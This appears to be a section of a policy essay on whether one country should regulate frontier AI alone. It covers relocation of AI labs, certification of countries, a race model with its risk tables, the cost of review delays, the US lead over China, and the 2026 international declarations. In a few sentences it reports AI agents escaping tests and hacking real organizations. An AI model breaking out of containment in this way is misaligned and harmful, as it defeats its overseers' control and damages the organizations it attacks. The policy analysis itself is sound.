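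An American laboratory would have much more trouble relocating. Its researchers could join a nearby competitor instead of moving their families abroad. Its existing data centers can't move, and new ones need a lot of electricity. Its investors and many of its largest customers are American, and Anthropic has listed its shares on Nasdaq. Chips might be the biggest obstacle. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it has an exclusion for companies with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A laboratory that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose that exclusion just as it needed chips for a new data center.

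A company also can't avoid a rule on market access by moving its headquarters. If every covered model sold in the United States needs a certificate, a laboratory in Singapore needs one too. The more realistic danger is that a company keeps its headquarters in San Francisco and does its riskiest training run in a data center abroad. A law can prevent this by applying to any developer whose ultimate parent company is American, wherever the training takes place. The November rule already uses this test for Chinese companies. The test wouldn't cover a laboratory founded abroad from the start. Over ten or twenty years, founders choosing to start laboratories abroad may be the more important effect, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

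### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose extending a domestic standard to other countries through an international organization. The organization would certify countries, and each country would license its own companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. It might, for example, have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Because national officials would do the inspections, the international organization wouldn't need to see most of the companies' secrets. Countries too small to have inspectors could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

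Participating countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export chips to it. They could also require countries to apply these restrictions in order to be certified. Governments usually need the political will to punish another country for breaking an agreement, but here the restrictions would apply by default, and a government that made an exception would risk losing its own certificate.

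Trager and colleagues based the idea on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The international body that combats money laundering, which names countries with weak controls, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This suggests that judging whole countries can change their laws. It's much less clear how far this approach reduced money laundering, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

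A large market could start some of this alone. The US aviation regulator already judges whether other countries supervise their airlines properly, and it can ban airlines from countries that don't from flying to the United States. It uses standards written by an international organization, but no comparable standard exists for AI, so the United States would have to use its own, which would make a trade dispute more likely. Trade law allows restrictions that protect safety or national security, but the agreement on technical barriers to trade relies heavily on international standards to distinguish real safety rules from favors to local companies.

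The export half would be the easiest to start. The November chip rule already singles out five countries because Commerce considers their risk of diversion higher than normal, and Commerce has said it will watch for others that tolerate evasion. A safety version could instead give countries easier access to chips if they license large training runs. Malaysia might well agree, since its data centers need the chips. China would have less reason to, because the United States already denies it the most advanced chips and so has less left to withhold. Commerce would also have to weigh the policy against its aim of promoting American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the United States as committed to promoting that technology around the world, and any country refused American chips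 might buy from another supplier.

Import restrictions on products made with the help of uncertified models would be much harder to enforce. A government can block an uncertified chatbot, but it can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design a bolt or a bank's software. Inspectors can follow certified timber from the forest to the shop, but an engineer can copy a model's answer into a drawing and leave no trace. If Chinese models were uncertified, the rule would also affect American companies early on, because Airbnb and DoorDash have built them into their services.

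Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later. A group of aligned countries would be quicker to set up than a global body, and its members would trust each other with more information, but countries outside it would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. A single country can prepare for such a group by publishing its criteria and accepting certificates from any government that meets them. The most useful early members would be the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose companies make essential chips or the machines and materials needed to produce them. If only the United States took part, the arrangement could end with the next administration.

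## Whether one country gains or loses by going first

A country that requires certification before others do bears the burden immediately, while some of the benefits depend on what the others do next. The argument against going first is that tests and safeguards take time, which a rival country without the rule can use to catch up and pull ahead. The most dangerous models would then come from a place where the rule doesn't apply, so the first country would have lost its lead and be hardly any safer.

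McBride and Thierer (2025) make this argument about the United States in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They expect other nations to use any new limits on the American industry to catch up with it or even overtake it, and they think authoritarian governments would cheat on a treaty whenever their security seemed to depend on it. They wrote in January 2025, before AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations, so having no rule looked less risky than it does now.

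Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants AI development to slow down but accepts part of this reasoning. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. On this view, a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety.

### A model of the race

A simple mathematical model gives the same result under certain assumptions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these parts:

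- Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

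Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a win by another team, so this raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, in which case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, and this lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

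Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

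Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in most cases so does adding teams. The risk falls as skill matters more, which µ measures. For two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities, it drops from 67% at µ = 1 to 23% at µ = 4. The teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own.

The last column of the table is probably closest to the race between the United States and China, because public tests show roughly who is ahead. The leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity before the second team gains by undercutting it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, its safety level is s, and the enmity is e. The second team can win only by setting its safety 0.3 below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of s − 0.3. If it holds back, it gets s(1 − e). With e = 0.5, the two payoffs are equal at s = 0.6, and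 above that the second team does better by undercutting. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

The model has no governments, but suppose the leader's country requires complete safety. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it will, because that gives it a higher payoff than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's success. The rule lowers the risk of disaster from 40% to just over 30%, but it leaves the country that adopted it worse off, because the rival wins and the leader's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.35.

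The result is different if the leader also has a close competitor at home. Suppose two American companies are 0.05 apart, and the nearest foreign team is 0.6 behind the leader. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 to stay ahead of the other American company, and the risk of disaster is 90%. A rule that requires complete safety from both companies removes that risk. The foreign team still holds back, because it could win only with a safety level below 0.4, which is worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets from an American success.

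These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes one finish line and one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, learn from each other's work, and can do harm without being in the lead. But the model suggests that a national rule is most useful when the closest competitors are in the same country.

### What a delay costs

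In a hypothetical case, country A requires a review before release and country B doesn't. A's leading developer finishes a model on January 1, and B's developer will finish an equally good one six months later, on July 1. Each developer would normally finish a new generation every six months.

| | 30-day review | Nine-month review |
|---|---|---|
| A releases its model | January 31 | October 1 |
| Gap in released models, if A keeps developing during reviews | A is 5 months ahead | B is 3 months ahead |
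| Gap at the third generation, if each review stops work on the next model | A is 3 months ahead | B is 21 months ahead |

The last two rows show that the effect of a review depends heavily on whether it delays development or only release. If A's developer can work on the next model during the review, the delay doesn't add up from one generation to the next. Even under the nine-month review, A would have the better models inside its laboratories, and its government could let hospitals or the armed forces use them early. A would mainly lose sales and the benefits to ordinary users. If each review stops development, even a 30-day review would use up the whole lead after six generations, or about three and a half years. A training authorization that pauses work is therefore much riskier for the leader than a release approval of the same length.

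The example also assumes that B develops its models independently. If B gets much of its ability by training on answers from A's released models, delaying A's release delays B too. In the extreme case, where B always matches A's model six months after its release, A could spend nine months on a review and keep its entire lead. China is probably somewhere between these two cases. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), three US agencies accused Chinese developers in September of extracting abilities from American models in this way. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it.

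B also can't speed up just because A has slowed down. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company short of chips was presumably already going as fast as it could.

"Six months ahead" can mean two things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published estimates usually give the first figure because it needs no forecast, but what the leader loses by delaying depends on the second. If the follower is accelerating, it might close a six-month gap in four months.

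### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, cites a more recent Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It adds that tighter chip rules and better defenses against copying might widen the gap to nine months.

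Other measures make the race look closer. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models were only 3% behind on the LiveBench tests, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But on a broader index from Artificial Analysis, the best public American model recently scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. A small difference in scores doesn't necessarily mean a short gap in time, because even a much better model can't score far ahead on a test that is too easy. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by September. All these estimates leave out models that companies haven't released.

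A 30-day review would use about a seventh of a seven-month lead, provided developers can keep working during it. It would leave three months of even the smallest gap Epoch has recorded. A nine-month review would exceed nearly every published estimate of the lead. So the argument against going first is strong when reviews are long and fairly weak when they are short. The government's delays to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 each lasted less than three weeks and came nowhere close to ending the United States' lead.

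Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, doubts that any lead would satisfy American officials. People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could slow down, but none could say how far. Qian argues that many of them mistake China's ambitions for achievements, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. It seems reasonable to ask anyone who thinks it is too early for a rule how large a lead they would need before accepting one.

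China also has its own rule, which requires chatbots to pass tests before release, and its developers have still kept within about a year of the frontier. Those tests don't restrict training, so they may burden developers less than a serious check for catastrophic risks would. But the developers' progress is evidence that a test before release doesn't have to cripple an industry.

### What a national rule achieves on its own

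Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued in September that governments should not wait for a treaty, because companies could carry on undisturbed during the years it takes to negotiate one. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he thinks the EU and the United States could already rein in the leading developers by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison. He may be too optimistic about hacking laws, since prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is hard when an AI agent breaks out of a test. But he is right that those two governments can reach most of the companies that matter.

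That concentration is a good reason for the United States in particular to act. If the leading models keep coming from American companies, an American rule will cover each new danger when it first appears. The protection won't last, because Chinese models will probably reach the same level several months later. Zhipu's newest model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. But five months is long enough to repair a lot of software, so a national rule can give people time to prepare even when it can't stop a dangerous ability from eventually appearing elsewhere.

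A country can also reduce harm from its own developers by acting alone. How much it gains depends on how many users switch to models outside the rule. In a hypothetical example, an untested domestic model does one unit of harm per user, a certified one does half a unit, and a foreign one does two. If a share m of users switches to the foreign model, the average harm per user is 0.5(1 − m) + 2m, which is below 1 as long as fewer than a third of users switch. A rule can therefore do more good than harm even if many users switch to models it doesn't cover. The case for acting alone is stronger for accidents inside a developer's own laboratory, because they don't depend on which model users choose.

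Developers have reason to want a binding rule. A company that chooses to spend an extra month on safety may lose customers to a domestic competitor that doesn't, but if both have to spend the month, neither loses ground to the other. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed mandatory rules, and in July employees of several rival companies signed a joint statement about the pace of AI development. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling that pace, but didn't yet ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026). A company may also favor rules that are easy for it and expensive for smaller competitors, so its support isn't proof that a rule is good.

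The employees' statement suggests that its signatories don't think a domestic rule would be enough. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, similarly said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards will need international cooperation. They are probably right that a national law isn't enough, but that is no reason to delay passing one.

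National experience would also help with a later international agreement. Negotiators would need tests that work and people who know how to inspect a training run, and governments can develop both at home. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that international systems for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical measures. Inspectors' legal powers would not carry over, because a court order that lets an inspector enter a building in California has no force in Hangzhou.

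A further objection is that a country that has already restricted itself has less to offer in a negotiation. If the United States already reviews every model for 90 days, China gets nothing in return for agreeing to do the same. A law could avoid this by setting a 30-day review and extending it to 90 days once other countries adopted an equivalent review. It could also let officials suspend the review if a rival overtook the country, though developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival was.

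### Whether others followed in the past

The case for going first is much better if other countries follow. They sometimes have.

A convention signed in Paris in 1919 required airworthiness certificates for international flights. The United States never ratified it, but began certifying aircraft under its own Air Commerce Act of 1926, which the industry supported because crashes were scaring away passengers. In 1944 the Chicago Convention committed countries to recognizing each other's certificates if these met international minimum standards. National and international rules developed together, so it's hard to say how much the American law contributed to the Chicago Convention. The 18 years between the two would also be far too slow for AI.

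Oil tankers are a better example of one country's rule spreading to others. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law in 1990 that required new tankers visiting American ports to have double hulls and phased out older ships. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar rule for new tankers worldwide, although it also allowed another design that the United States didn't accept. The rule was easy to spread because the United States imported more oil than any other country, a tanker has the same hull in every port, and an inspector can see whether the second hull is there.

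California set exhaust limits for new cars starting with the 1966 models, and similar federal limits applied from the 1968 models. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's stricter limits instead of the federal ones, and more than a dozen have. For years carmakers built separate versions for California and the rest of the country, so the limits spread mainly because legislators copied them. A higher authority can also intervene, as in 2025, when Congress and President Trump revoked federal permission for several of California's newest standards and the state sued.

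The European Union's attempt to charge airlines for emissions from intercontinental flights failed. From January 2012, the EU required every airline using its airports to hold permits for the carbon dioxide from the whole flight, including the part outside Europe. The cost per passenger was small, and the EU's highest court upheld the law. But China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. That November, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for these flights. In 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization agreed on a weaker scheme, under which airlines pay to offset some of the growth in their emissions.

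Airlines needed access to Europe about as much as tanker owners needed access to America, so a large market wasn't enough. The difference seems to be that powerful governments saw the European charge as a tax on flights over their own territory and were willing to retaliate. An AI rule that requires tests for every model sold in a country is more like the tanker rule, but one governing how a Chinese company trains its models in China is more like the airline charge and would probably get a similar response.

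Four cases can't show how often other countries follow, particularly since people tend to remember the rules that spread. AI also differs from all four in an important way, because a government might expect it to provide a decisive military advantage.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has studied why European rules often spread to the rest of the world, a pattern she calls the Brussels effect. She gives five conditions for it, which can also be applied to the United States.

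| Condition | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Yes | Yes |
| The capacity to regulate | Growing, but technical standards are late | Low, since CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director |
| The will to set strict rules | Yes, though it has delayed some of them | Some in Congress, little in the White House |
| A target that can't move away | Yes for sales, no for training | Yes for sales, mostly for training |
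| Companies find it impractical to make different versions for different markets | Partly | Partly |

The fourth condition favors rules about sales over rules about training, because a developer can move a training run to another country but can't move its customers. The possibility of such a move matters less to the United States, which controls the supply of the chips.

How far the fifth condition holds depends on what the standard requires. If a European regulator requires developers to remove instructions for making pathogens from their training data, a company that complies will probably sell the same model everywhere, because a second training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the regulator requires a filter that blocks dangerous requests, the company can leave it off outside Europe. Standards for data and training are harder to check than standards for filters, but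 they should spread more easily through the market.

A company can also stay out of the market. McBride and Thierer report that many AI companies have refused to release models to Europeans. Companies are more likely to do this with a new product, which they can launch in Europe later, than with one that already has millions of paying customers there.

Bradford's conditions mainly explain why companies adopt a foreign rule voluntarily. Governments may also copy the rule into their own law, as American states did with car emissions. A government that lacks the staff to design tests can save money by copying another government's.

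### Convergence and resistance in 2026

By mid-2026 many countries' rules had started to look alike. GCSP points out that South Korea's AI law, a Chinese framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all use a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP for the most advanced systems. It also finds growing agreement on testing models before release and reporting serious incidents. But the EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the American testing arrangement is officially voluntary. Similar rules also don't prove that one country followed another, because regulators everywhere read the same research.

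On September 21, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint call for stronger control of advanced AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and of the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries the next day. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify them.

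The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the statement as a call for binding measures, but it doesn't bind anyone, and none of its signatories promised to pass a law. The governments with the most influence over AI did not sign it, including those of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The statement is therefore good evidence that mandatory testing has become a respectable position, but much weaker evidence that governments would follow a country that introduced it.

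Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed a declaration in Paris on November 9, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize. The declaration therefore relies on national rules, and it will achieve little in countries that don't have any. The developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and that it isn't clear how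 anyone would enforce the commitments.

President Trump has opposed new restrictions. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he vowed shortly before the September call not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and that before meeting Xi Jinping later that week he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

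Xi Jinping sounds more favorable to regulation. In November he called for China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. It's hard to know how much this means, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down, and Beijing hasn't offered to let foreign inspectors see its training runs. It also objected when the United States tightened its chip rules three days before Xi met Trump.

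Still, the two governments have begun to cooperate on a few narrow matters. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and in November they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. For now, neither has much that the other could easily adopt, because China's published pass marks are mostly for political and social content and the main American benchmark for hacking is secret.
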